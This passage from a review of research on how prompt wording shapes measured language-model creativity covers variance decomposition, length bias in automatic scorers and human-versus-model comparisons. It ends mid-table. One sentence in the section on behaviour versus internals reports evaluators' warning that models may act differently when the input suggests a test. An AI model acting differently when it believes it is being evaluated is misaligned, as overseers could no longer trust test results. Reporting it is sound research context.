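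The ban on colons unintentionally reduced the proportion of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points. Models tend to present an idea as a title, a colon and a description. Without that format, they wrote single sentences and often repeated the same ones, including more than 100 exact copies of common ideas such as building a miniature greenhouse. Some of the drop is probably due to wording, since the software would count the same greenhouse idea as two unique ideas if two lists gave it different titles.

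Average originality hardly changed under the ban, but the effect differed by model. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.03 to 3.82, while GPT 5.2's rose from 3.50 to 3.65.

### A prompt that suits one model and not another

These opposite effects are an interaction. The creative role's effects on xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B show one more clearly.

| Model | Plain request | Creative role | Gain |
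|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 | 4.39 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 | 3.51 | 0.12 |
| Average | 3.455 | 3.95 | 0.495 |

With no interaction, both models would gain the average 0.495 points. Grok would then go from 3.71 to 4.20 and Llama from 3.20 to 3.70. The interaction is the difference between the real score and this expected one:

$$I_{mp} = \bar{Y}_{mp} - (\bar{Y}_{m} + \bar{Y}_{p} - \bar{Y})$$

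For Grok with the role, the model's average is 3.955, the prompt's average is 3.95 and the overall average is 3.7025. If the effects of model and prompt simply added, the score would be 4.2025. The actual score is about 0.19 higher, and this difference is the interaction. In a table of two models and two prompts, all four interactions have the same size, so the others are −0.19 for Grok with the plain request, +0.19 for Llama with the plain request and −0.19 for Llama with the role. The role raised scores by about half a point on average, but by about 0.9 for Grok and 0.1 for Llama.

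Prompts affect models differently, so a ranking from one prompt may not hold for another. Grok ranked first of the twelve models for originality with the role, third with the plain request and eleventh with the step-by-step prompt, where even Llama beat it. Gemini 3 Pro's rank varied less, coming first with eight prompts and second with the other two.

Grok's fall to eleventh was an exception, since it ranked in the top six with the other nine prompts. Scores are also close together. With the plain request, only 0.22 points separate third place from last, so a change of 0.2 points can move a model many places. Gemini 3 Pro's rank is stable mainly because it leads by a wide margin.

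The prompt also affects how far apart the models score. The variance between models was 0.037 with the plain request and 0.112 with the role. The researchers recommend prompts like the one with the role for benchmarks because they separate the models better. But such a benchmark would favour models that respond well to flattering roles, which is only one part of being original.

### How much the 36% depends on the choice of prompts

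The prompt's share depends on which prompts and models the researchers chose. A rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives nearly the original result when all ten prompts are included. Without the three successful prompts, the prompt's share falls to about 9% and the model's rises to about 67%. With all ten prompts but without Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt's share is about 47% and the model's is about 23%.

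The researchers give a narrow confidence interval for the prompt's share, from 35.82% to 37.14%. They calculated it by resampling the runs within each combination of model and prompt, so it covers only sampling variation, not how the share would change with ten other prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, shows how wide the uncertainty from the choice of prompts can be. With four prompts, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, and its confidence interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996.

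Kishore's tutorial is about models that rate language learners' writing, but one of its rules also applies here. A paraphrase that adds a criterion should count as a different test. By that rule, the warning against generic ideas creates a new task, as does any request for weird ideas.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, followed a similar rule, requiring prompt variants to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, and found far smaller effects. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance on a safety benchmark and 2.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four variants. These are shares of the uncertainty in a benchmark's average, so they aren't directly comparable with the 36%. A multiple-choice question also leaves much less room for wording to matter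 than a request for uses for a bottle.

Which prompts to include depends on the question. A test of whether a score is reliable should vary only the wording, and for a plastic bottle that suggests the prompt accounts for a small share. The demanding prompts should be included when the question is whether better instructions can produce more original ideas. The 36% applies to this second question, for one set of instructions.

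The study also used only one object. The researchers cite earlier work that found the choice of object has little effect on creativity scores, but they acknowledge that the shares could differ for other objects and especially for other tasks, such as coding or mathematics.

### Longer ideas score higher

The automatic scorer tended to give longer ideas higher originality scores, with a correlation of 0.35 across all the ideas. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, also wrote the longest ideas, at 125 characters on average.

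The researchers corrected for length by predicting each score from the number of characters and ranking the models on what was left. Gemini stayed first, and the reasoning version of Qwen rose from sixth to third. They conclude that the best models are more original, not just wordier. But they don't report whether the prompt's 36% holds after the same correction. If the creative role makes models write longer ideas, some of its gain could come from length.

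Domanti and colleagues measured the effect of length directly. They took 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, written by 81 psychology students and by ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Two trained people and three automatic scorers (OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o itself) rated the full answers. The automatic scorers then rated the core ideas alone, such as "Portable Zen Garden" without the description of the sand, the pebbles and the toothpick rake. The table compares ChatGPT with the more original half of the students.

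| Scorer | Full answers, ChatGPT | Full answers, students | Core ideas, ChatGPT | Core ideas, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.99 | 2.11 | not rated | not rated |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

All three automatic scorers gave ChatGPT's full answers higher scores than the students', while the human raters scored the students higher. When the answers were cut to their core ideas, the students also scored higher on all three automatic scorers, although OCSAI's difference was only marginally significant. GPT-4o's rating of ChatGPT's ideas fell by 1.43 points. Cutting an answer may remove some originality along with the padding, but the human raters had scored the students higher based on the full answers.

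Length doesn't explain all of the models' lead over people on automatic scorers. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded answers from seven models to be less wordy while keeping the ideas. The models' typical lead over 30 people shrank from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80. Domanti and colleagues describe an earlier test in which OCSAI also scored the models' core ideas higher than people's.

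A length bias is hard to notice because it can make the scores look more reliable. Any bias that all the raters share looks like a real difference between the answers. In Kishore's simulated data, three model raters gave longer texts extra points with every prompt and on every run. Their average rating correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual agreement checks. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with the length of the text.

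### Adding facts to the prompt

The same problem affects an experiment that Wong and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, in which they added facts to AUT prompts. Four open-weight models wrote 20 uses for each of six objects, including a fork and a teapot, under each of six conditions, for a total of 2,880 answers. In four of the conditions, the prompt included a fact sheet of about 50 words, and GPT-5 wrote a new one for each answer.

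The facts were about the object itself, something similar, something as dissimilar as possible, or something chosen at random. A program chose the similar and dissimilar topics by their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For the fork, the similar topic was a pitchfork and the dissimilar one was the Friesian horse. The fifth condition used verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, and the sixth added nothing. The four models rated all the answers from 1 to 100. Flexibility is the number of groups a program sorted each set of 20 answers into.

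| Added text | Creativity | Novelty | Value | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 9.4 |
| Facts about the object | 85.9 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 9.8 |
| Facts about something similar | 86.0 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| Facts about something dissimilar | 83.0 | 81.1 | 70.5 | 12.4 |
| Facts about something random | 88.1 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 8.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 79.2 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 9.0 |

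Wong and colleagues conclude that the kind of context determines which quality improves. They recommend random facts for originality, dissimilar ones for a wider range of ideas, and facts about the object or something similar for usefulness.

Scores differ much less among the four kinds of facts than between any facts and none, at least for creativity and novelty. We would expect this if the judges mainly rewarded longer and more detailed answers. The examples that Wong and colleagues print fit this explanation. Without facts, a model used seven words to suggest loosening the soil of a small potted plant. With facts about the Friesian horse, it wrote a sentence about teasing tangles out of the horse's leg hair and added that a special comb would be better.

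Some answers given with high-scoring kinds of context barely count as answers. Given the history of the fork, a model suggested carving meat, which is what early forks were for. Given facts about pitchforks, it suggested fighting with a pitchfork. The higher flexibility for dissimilar facts may also come from the vocabulary. The program sorted answers by the words they contained, and facts about a horse bring in words that no other answer has. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest grouping the answers by meaning as a check.

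### What a single run can hide

Many comparisons of prompts rely on one answer per prompt, which can put the wrong prompt ahead. Over 100 runs with each prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 3.88 with the list of domains and 3.73 with the creative role, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.19. If the scores follow bell curves, the creative role would score higher in about one in four comparisons that run each prompt once.

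Running each prompt only once can also produce an effect where none exists. Qwen 3 235B averaged 3.39 with both the plain request and the spelling errors. With one run of each, the two scores would differ by at least 0.2 points about 30% of the time, and a researcher could wrongly report that spelling errors help or harm creativity. Trying many prompts makes the problem worse. Someone who runs ten equally good prompts once each and keeps the best can expect its score to be about 0.14 points too high, a good part of the real gains in the table of prompts.

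More runs solve only part of the problem, because they reduce the sampling variation and leave the interaction as it was. If a researcher compares two prompts on $M$ models with $n$ runs each, the variance of the measured difference around the true average difference for all models is

$$\frac{2}{M}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}\right).$$

One run on one model gives an error of about 0.19 points, given the standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.09 from the bottle experiment. A hundred runs on the same model reduce the error only to 0.14, while one run on each of twelve models reduces it to 0.055 with far fewer calls. In Kishore's simulation, spreading calls over several models and prompts also improved the reliability of ratings much more than repeating the same call did. A user who has already chosen a model doesn't need to worry about the interaction, so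 more runs are the right choice.

The researchers found that a list's average originality stabilizes after relatively few runs, but they recommend at least 50 to capture the full spread and the rare excellent lists. Grok produced 66 of the lists in the top 1%, mostly because of the creative role. Each score averages a whole list, which smooths out the differences between ideas, so a user who takes only the first idea will see more variation than these figures show.

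Sampling variation also affects tasks with right answers. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-4o the same data science questions 100 times each, and on some of the medium and hard ones a single run was about as likely to be wrong as right. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) shows that setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation on reasoning problems. Across 30 runs per model, the scores overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse the ranking.

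### Fourteen models and two wordings

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found even more variation between runs. They gave 14 models the DAT, which requires naming ten unrelated nouns. Each model took it 100 times with a prompt that named the test and 100 times with an otherwise identical prompt that did not. Scores are percentiles relative to 8,907 people, so 60 means better than 60% of them.

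Mistral Nemo averaged 48.8 with the test's name in the prompt, and 45 of its 100 attempts scored below the human midpoint and 55 above it. A researcher who ran the test only once could have reported either that the model beats the average person or that it doesn't. GPT-4.5 averaged 74.6 but scored below the midpoint six times, and only Llama 3.3 scored above it every time.

Naming the test in the prompt raised the average score from 52.6 to 60.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, from 49.5 to 78.1, while a small DeepSeek model fell from 33.4 to 22.9. The name adds no instructions, so it probably raised scores by connecting the request with texts about the test and its high-scoring answers. Haase and colleagues compare this effect to that of telling people that a test measures creativity.

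One study gave models the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) with two prompts, one that asked for practical and feasible uses and another that allowed silly or strange ones. Each model had four trials, and an automatic scorer rated originality. The average percentile was 63.5 with the practical prompt and 70.9 with the looser one. Even with the looser prompt, only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores.

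The ranking changed a lot between the two prompts. GPT-4o was twelfth of the 14 models with the practical prompt and first with the other, while Mistral Nemo went from first to eighth. Some of this is probably chance, because there were few trials and the models' averages with the practical prompt were close together. But the scorer measured only originality, so following the instruction to be practical lowered a model's score.

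## Comparing machines with people when the prompt is a free choice

Changing the prompt's wording moved GPT-4o from twelfth to first among 14 models, and it can also move a model from below the human average to above it. Studies that compare models with people contradict each other, probably because their methods differ, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). The studies differ in the prompts they used, how long people had to answer, how many attempts people and models made, and which people took part.

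### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the AUT

Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, compared GPT-3 with 42 psychology students in Amsterdam. The students had two minutes per object to list creative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. GPT-3's prompt asked for nine or ten creative uses and defined creative ideas as those that strike people as "clever, unusual, interesting, uncommon, humorous, innovative, or different". The researchers had chosen this prompt, the version of GPT-3 and its settings in two earlier experiments, aiming to get the most valid and most creative answers.

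Two judges rated the answers without knowing where they came from. The students' answers were more original and slightly more surprising, while GPT-3's were more useful. The researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-3, whereas the students got one short instruction, and Stevenson and colleagues themselves ask whether the comparison was fair. Since the unfairness favored GPT-3, it makes the students' lead in originality more convincing, at least for GPT-3.

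A year later the chatbots were ahead in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023). The study gave 256 people and three chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai, which ran on GPT-3) almost the same instructions. Both were told that ideas could be "silly or strange" as long as they were creative, and that quality mattered more than quantity. People had 30 seconds for each of four objects (a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle) and typically typed three ideas of one to three words. To match this, the researchers asked the chatbots for one to six ideas of the same length.

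Six people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing that some came from chatbots. The table shows the ratings averaged over the four objects.

| Rating | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, average | 2.47 | 2.91 |
| Best answer per object, average | 3.18 | 3.61 |
| All answers, highest-scoring person or session | 3.56 | 3.69 |
| Best answer per object, highest-scoring person or session | 4.25 | 4.63 |

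Part of the gap comes from weak human answers. Raters had to give common uses low scores and illogical or missing answers a 1, and some people probably ran out of time. In 7% of trials, a person's best idea scored below 2, which never happened with a chatbot.

The paper's title holds for single objects, in that no chatbot session beat the best person on the rope, the pencil or the candle. But different people may have been best on different objects, and over all four objects the highest-scoring chatbot session beat all 256 people.

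### GPT-4 takes the Torrance test

Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, gave GPT-4 the verbal TTCT eight times, each in a new chat. They typed in the test's instructions exactly as written, except that they described the pictures in words because GPT-4 couldn't yet see them. They also tested 24 students. Research assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand so the scorers at STS couldn't identify them.

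GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for fluency and originality in all eight tests, compared with 2,718 students STS had tested earlier. For flexibility it scored between the 93rd and 99th percentiles. The 24 students averaged around the 60th percentile on all three measures.

GPT-4 had a large advantage because the students worked against the clock, while GPT-4 was limited only by the maximum number of answers the test allows. The test awards originality points for each answer, so people who list more ideas usually score higher. The originality result therefore partly measures fluency again. The flexibility scores are consistent with this, since GPT-4's did not differ significantly from the students' on at least three of the six tasks.

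### Four studies with ten words

Researchers can easily give people and models the same instructions on the DAT. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people, asking both to list ten words "as different from each other as possible". GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro scored about level with it. GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did clearly worse than GPT-4.

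When the researchers asked the models only to "make a list of 10 words", every model scored significantly lower, so the models were responding to the request for words far apart in meaning. When told to use "a strategy that relies on varying etymology" (words with different historical roots), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher than with the standard instructions. Suggesting a thesaurus also raised GPT-4's score. At the highest of three temperatures, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the people.

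Nobody suggested that the 100,000 people use etymology. That suggestion might have helped them too, and the 2024 preprint of the paper proposes testing whether the same changes in instructions affect people and models similarly.

The 2026 version added models released up to June 2025. Several of these beat the average person, but the most creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model.

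Other studies using the same test disagree about whether people or models score higher on average. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, gave 151 people and GPT-4 the same instructions and found that GPT-4 scored higher. According to Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Shen and Uzzi's *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026) covers 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers and puts people slightly ahead. An early version of Shen and Uzzi's study, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found that people's advantage was among the highest scores.

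The newest of these studies, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026), is mainly about model size. The researchers collected 700 answers from each of 35 models and used the average score of 26,585 people (80.86) as a reference line. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. They conclude that size alone may not keep improving this kind of creativity. However, they used one prompt throughout, so the levelling-off may partly reflect the limits of that prompt.

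### A novelist's titles

In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) matched GPT-4 Turbo against a much stronger opponent, the prize-winning Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron. Each side made up 30 film titles, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60. In the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was competing with Pron, mentioned two of his honours, and asked for a synopsis that was creative, appealing and of literary value. They did not refine the prompt, because they considered careful prompting a form of collaboration.

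Six critics and literary scholars rated the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, roughly double GPT-4's score. GPT-4 did particularly badly on originality of style, scoring 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish, compared with Pron's 1.70.

GPT-4 did better with Pron's titles than with its own. Its rating for originality of style rose by 57%, though from a low base, and experts' ratings of whether its texts belonged in an anthology rose by 45%. Its creativity rating did not rise significantly. The researchers ran six tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and none of the gains would clearly remain significant after a correction.

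The experts saw each title along with its text, so a good title might have made the writing look better. If so, Pron's texts should also have gained from his titles, but several of their ratings were slightly higher with GPT-4's titles. Pron explained that he disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to take them in a completely different direction.

### Who is told to be original

Suppose an experimenter asks people for uses for a brick but asks a model for original uses. If the model's answers are more original, the difference in instructions could be the whole reason. *Examining the Idea Density and Semantic Distance of Responses Given by AI* (2024) found that asking for originality had a significant effect on a model's answers, and notes that it has had one in human samples too. The students who imagined they were eccentric poets are a related case.

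Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, cite research in which explicit instructions to be creative improved people's scores, and a meta-analysis in which longer time limits made people's answers more original. They repeated Koivisto and Grassini's experiment with 100 new participants. Half got the original instructions and 30 seconds per object. The other half had two minutes and read that "both creative quality and quantity matter".

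With the original set-up, the chatbots again scored higher than people on both the average answer and the best one. With the new set-up, people's best answers improved enough to remove the chatbots' lead on that measure. The chatbots got the new wording too, but their best answers did not improve significantly. The chatbots kept their lead on the average answer.

Time and wording changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Both versions also included a request for creative ideas, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that request. The three raters agreed only weakly (0.41, where 1 is perfect), which makes a real difference harder to detect. Still, the same comparison between people and chatbots had two different outcomes within one study, and the chatbots were the same apart from one addition.

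### Who gets more attempts

The five comparisons in the table gave the two sides very different opportunities.

| Comparison | People | Models | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues | One try, two minutes per object | 144 runs of GPT-3 | Two people |
| Koivisto and Grassini | One try, 30 seconds per object | 11 sessions per chatbot | Six people and a distance formula |
| Guzik and colleagues | One try within the usual time limits | Eight tests without a time limit | Scorers at STS |
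| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | One list | 500 lists per model | A distance formula |
| Marco and colleagues | One text per title | One text per title and language | Six literary experts |

Extra attempts raise a model's best score but not its average, and adding people to a group has the same effect. Koivisto and Grassini compared 256 people with 33 chatbot sessions. If both had been equally good, a person would still have had the top score on any object about 89% of the time, since 256 of the 289 entrants were people. So the human win on three of the four objects is weak evidence that the best people are better than the best chatbots.

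Collecting more ideas per attempt has a similar effect. Haase and Hanel (2023), in *Artificial muses*, found six chatbots about as original as people, but they had prompted the chatbots with "What else?" to get more ideas. Carolus and colleagues criticise them for not controlling for the number of ideas. The comparison was even more uneven in the 2023 experiment with complaints to GPT-4, which gave the model five rounds of prompting but used only two human answers per object.

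### Who chooses the prompt, and when

A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best one gives the model an advantage over people. Some of that advantage is luck, because the best of several scores tends to be too high. Stevenson and colleagues avoided the effect of luck by collecting fresh answers after they had chosen the prompt. The rest of the advantage is real, since the chosen prompt may suit the model better, but nobody tried several instructions on the students and kept the best.

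Choosing the prompt after seeing the scores can also change the result on the DAT. GPT-4 scored above the average person with the standard instructions, so it didn't need the etymology prompt to win. But one added sentence could lift a weaker model from just below the human average to above it, and a researcher who reported only that prompt could truthfully write that the model beats people.

### Average people or the best people

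Koivisto and Grassini's chatbots beat the average person, and GPT-4 Turbo lost to Pron. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A company replacing a routine brainstorming session might care about the first result, while a publisher would care about the second.

How researchers pick the best people also affects the comparison. Marco and colleagues chose Pron for his career, independently of their test, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues formed their top groups from the DAT scores themselves. Some people in the top tenth probably scored high partly by luck and would score lower if they took the test again. The models had no such advantage, because the researchers averaged all of the models' answers.

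This selection has a large effect. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve with the average of 80.86 that Zhuo and colleagues report and their standard deviation of 6.58. The top half would then average about

$$80.86 + 0.80 \times 6.58 \approx 86.1,$$

and the top tenth about 92.4. A model that scored 85.6 every time would beat about three quarters of all people and still lose to "the top half".

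The newest models may have passed that mark. In the 2026 persona study by Moon and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B averaged 89.1 with a plain prompt. If the study's scores are comparable with the human ones, that is above the average for the top half of people and close to the average for the top quarter.

### What a failure shows

In 2020 the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had published early experiments with GPT-3, argued that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but can't prove that it doesn't, because a failure may just be due to a bad prompt.

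To make this precise, let $s(p)$ be a model's average score with the prompt $p$, and let its ability be the highest average that any prompt would bring out:

$$A = \max_{p}\, s(p).$$

Every tested prompt gives a lower limit on $A$, because $A \geq s(p)$, and none gives an upper limit. On this view, the contest with Pron shows that GPT-4 Turbo could write at least as well as it did, but not how much better it might have written. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might have produced better texts.

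Repeated failure is still evidence against a model, and taking the argument too far would make it impossible for a model to fail. Suppose a capable model would succeed with three out of ten sensible prompts. The chance that ten unrelated prompts would all fail is then only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so ten failures would be a good reason to doubt that the model is capable. In practice, one team's prompts resemble each other, and ten of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three unrelated ones. A failure after a serious search, as with GPT-3 in 2022, is therefore stronger evidence than a failure with one untuned prompt.

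A single success can also mislead. In the contest with Pron, experts gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity eleven times, but no two experts gave it to the same text, so some of those marks may reflect one reader's taste. A model can also repeat an answer from its training data. When Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 other well-known creativity tests, some answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. So a success shows an ability only if it happens repeatedly, on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen, and with judges who agree.

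The same reasoning applies to people. A student who lists dull uses for a fork in 30 seconds may have better ones after two minutes, as the new participants in Carolus and colleagues' study did. Most published comparisons measure what each side does in one situation, not its ability in the sense of $A$. This is often the more practical comparison, since few users search for the best possible prompt.

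### Who gets the credit

Defining a model's ability as its best performance over all prompts is flawed, because one possible prompt contains a great poem and an instruction to copy it. Any model that can copy text would then count as able to write great poetry. Some of the credit for an answer has to go to the prompt, and if a model succeeds only with an expert's prompt, some may belong to the expert.

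Marco and colleagues think that supplying even a short title should count as co-authorship, since Pron's titles improved GPT-4's texts so much. That seems too strong, at least as a general rule. Pron wrote good synopses for GPT-4's titles, but few people would call GPT-4 his co-author, and a teacher who sets an essay question doesn't usually share the credit for the essay.

What the prompt contributes probably matters more. Someone can write an instruction to think across different domains, such as art and survival, once and use it for a bottle, a brick or a fork, and the model still has to find every idea. The optimized prompt for flash fiction, which prescribed a raindrop carrying people's memories, supplied the central idea of each story. A title contributes more than the general instruction but less than the flash fiction prompt.

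An experiment can also estimate the shares by giving a plain prompt and an expert's prompt to both a weak and a strong model. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Expert's prompt | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Together, the better prompt and the better model add 2.0 points. The better prompt adds 0.2 points with the weak model and 1.5 with the strong one, an average of 0.85. The stronger model adds 0.5 points with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the expert's, an average of 1.15. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. They depend on which model and prompt serve as the starting point, so they are estimates of each side's share under those conditions and don't settle the question of authorship. In this example, neither side deserves all the credit, because most of the gain appears only when the better prompt and the better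 model are combined.

This suggests that comparisons between models and people should match the amount of help each gets. Unaided people should be compared with a model given a plain request, and people who have had some coaching with a model given an expert's prompt.

### A fairer contest

In a fair experiment, the researchers would write a fixed set of prompts, say ten, and publish the list before collecting any answers. If they want to tune the prompts, they should do so on practice objects, such as a shoe and a bucket, and then run the comparison on different objects. They should put as much effort into improving the instructions for people, by trying several versions on pilot participants.

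Both sides would then get both plain and creative instructions. Let $M$ be the average score of the models and $H$ that of the people. The difference

$$(M_{\text{creative}} - M_{\text{plain}}) - (H_{\text{creative}} - H_{\text{plain}})$$

shows whether the request for creativity helps one side more than the other. If it comes out near zero, the choice of instructions hardly affects the comparison. If it is large, the researchers have to report two results and shouldn't average them into one. Carolus and colleagues come closest to this design, with two sets of instructions for both sides, but they would have needed a condition that didn't ask for creativity and a separate test of the time limit.

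Time is harder to equalize, because a model answers in seconds. The number and length of ideas are easier to match. Koivisto and Grassini did this, although they point out that the limits held the chatbots back. Researchers could run the test both with and without them. As in any test of prompts, judges should work blind and rate usefulness separately. Unpublished tasks would reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers. Guzik and colleagues chose the TTCT partly because STS keeps its tasks out of public view.

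The report should show all the scores, not just two averages. It would also help to give the chance that a randomly chosen model session beats a randomly chosen person. For the average rating, that chance is about 76%, based on the averages and standard deviations from Koivisto and Grassini and assuming bell curves, so the chatbots have a clear advantage but people win about one contest in four. For the best scores, the researchers could repeatedly draw 33 of the 256 people at random and compare the best of each group with the best of the 33 sessions.

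Researchers should be careful with repeated runs of one model, because eight tests of GPT-4 are more like one student taking the test eight times than eight students each taking it once. Even the 215,542 answers in Shen and Uzzi's study come from a limited set of models.

A model's answers may overlap heavily from run to run, which individual scores don't measure. In the DAT experiment by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope", and more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's contained "ocean". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. A thousand people would supply a far wider range of words than a thousand runs of GPT-4, even though GPT-4's average score is higher.

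Adding more companies' models may add less variety than it used to. Patel and colleagues gave the AUT to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between the answers of different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. They compared whole lists of uses, so similar formatting could account for some of the fall. They also collected only one answer per model and object, and they used a single kind of prompt and no human group, so they couldn't check whether better prompts restore the variety or how it compares with the variety among people.

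## Proposals to study prompting as a science

Most of the experiments so far treat the prompt as a way to get better answers or as a nuisance that makes scores hard to compare. Some researchers think prompting should be studied in its own right. Holtzman and Tan (2025) make the fullest case in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They argue that because developers train language models rather than program them, nobody knows in advance what a model can do, and the most direct way to find out is to give it text and see what it writes.

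### Prompt engineering and prompt science

Holtzman and Tan define prompt engineering as the search for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force and without trying to explain why it works. In prompt science, researchers vary the prompt to discover regularities in a model's output and then confirm them. Their claims must be falsifiable, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" raises scores on maths tests.

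The creativity literature contains both prompt engineering and prompt science. Morain and Ventura's 100-round search for a better joke prompt was engineering. Deng and colleagues did prompt science when they predicted which personas would work better, gave a reason, and tested it. The ranking of 35 prompts for product ideas is in between, because it compared the prompts systematically but explained few of the differences.

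Step-by-step reasoning is Holtzman and Tan's best example of a discovery made by prompting. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more maths problems if the prompt contained examples with the reasoning written out, and others then got a similar effect from the phrase "Let's think step by step". Developers later trained models to reason this way, which led to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Holtzman and Tan complain that people stop calling such a discovery prompting once it succeeds. But they overstate the role of prompting when they claim that nearly every major ability of language models first came to light this way. The phrase works only on models that are already large enough, so size and training deserve much of the credit.

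### Behaviour or internals

The main rival approach is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. Holtzman and Tan compare prompting to playing card games with an intelligent alien, and interpretability to dissecting it. They borrow three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, what steps it follows, and how the hardware carries them out. Prompting is strongest on the first level and interpretability on the third.

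In prompting experiments on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a model coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. Its skill therefore probably came from examples in the training text rather than a general grasp of the rule. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, worked out exactly how some small models do clock-style addition, where 9 plus 5 is 2, by turning the numbers into rotations around a circle. Prompting would be unlikely to reveal this, but the researchers' method is difficult to apply to models with billions of parameters.

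The two approaches can also work together. By measuring activations, Pai and colleagues found a possible reason why two-role prompts disappoint, which they could not have found from the answers alone.

Merely naming the DAT in the prompt changed how well models did on it, and evaluators now warn that models may act differently when the input suggests a test. This casts doubt on another claim by Holtzman and Tan, that models are easier to study than people because they don't behave differently under observation.

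### The charge that prompting is mere craft

Critics object that prompts can't be a reliable instrument because trivial changes of wording can change a model's answers. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is informative. A model with little context has to use small cues to infer who is writing and what they want, and an experimenter can use its sensitivity to find out which cues matter.

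Another criticism is prompt hacking, or trying prompts until one gives the desired result, much as a careless scientist tries statistical tests until one is significant. Holtzman and Tan call this criticism a category error. A model needs a prompt and a method of choosing words to produce an answer, so a score always depends on all three, just as a program's speed depends on the computer that runs it. They argue that "the real issue is insufficient prompt optimization."

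This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a score that doesn't depend on a prompt. But it doesn't account for luck, which inflates the highest score when many prompts are each scored once. More optimization increases this inflation unless the researcher collects fresh answers afterwards.

### How much of a better model's gain comes from the user

If prompting is a skill that matters, people should get more from a better model when they change how they prompt it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 participants one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts and could win an $8 bonus on top of their $4 pay.

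The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt first. They generated ten images from every prompt and compared each image with the target using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They then reran the prompts written for each model on both models. The table shows the gain in similarity over the images DALL-E 2 made from its own users' prompts.

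| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
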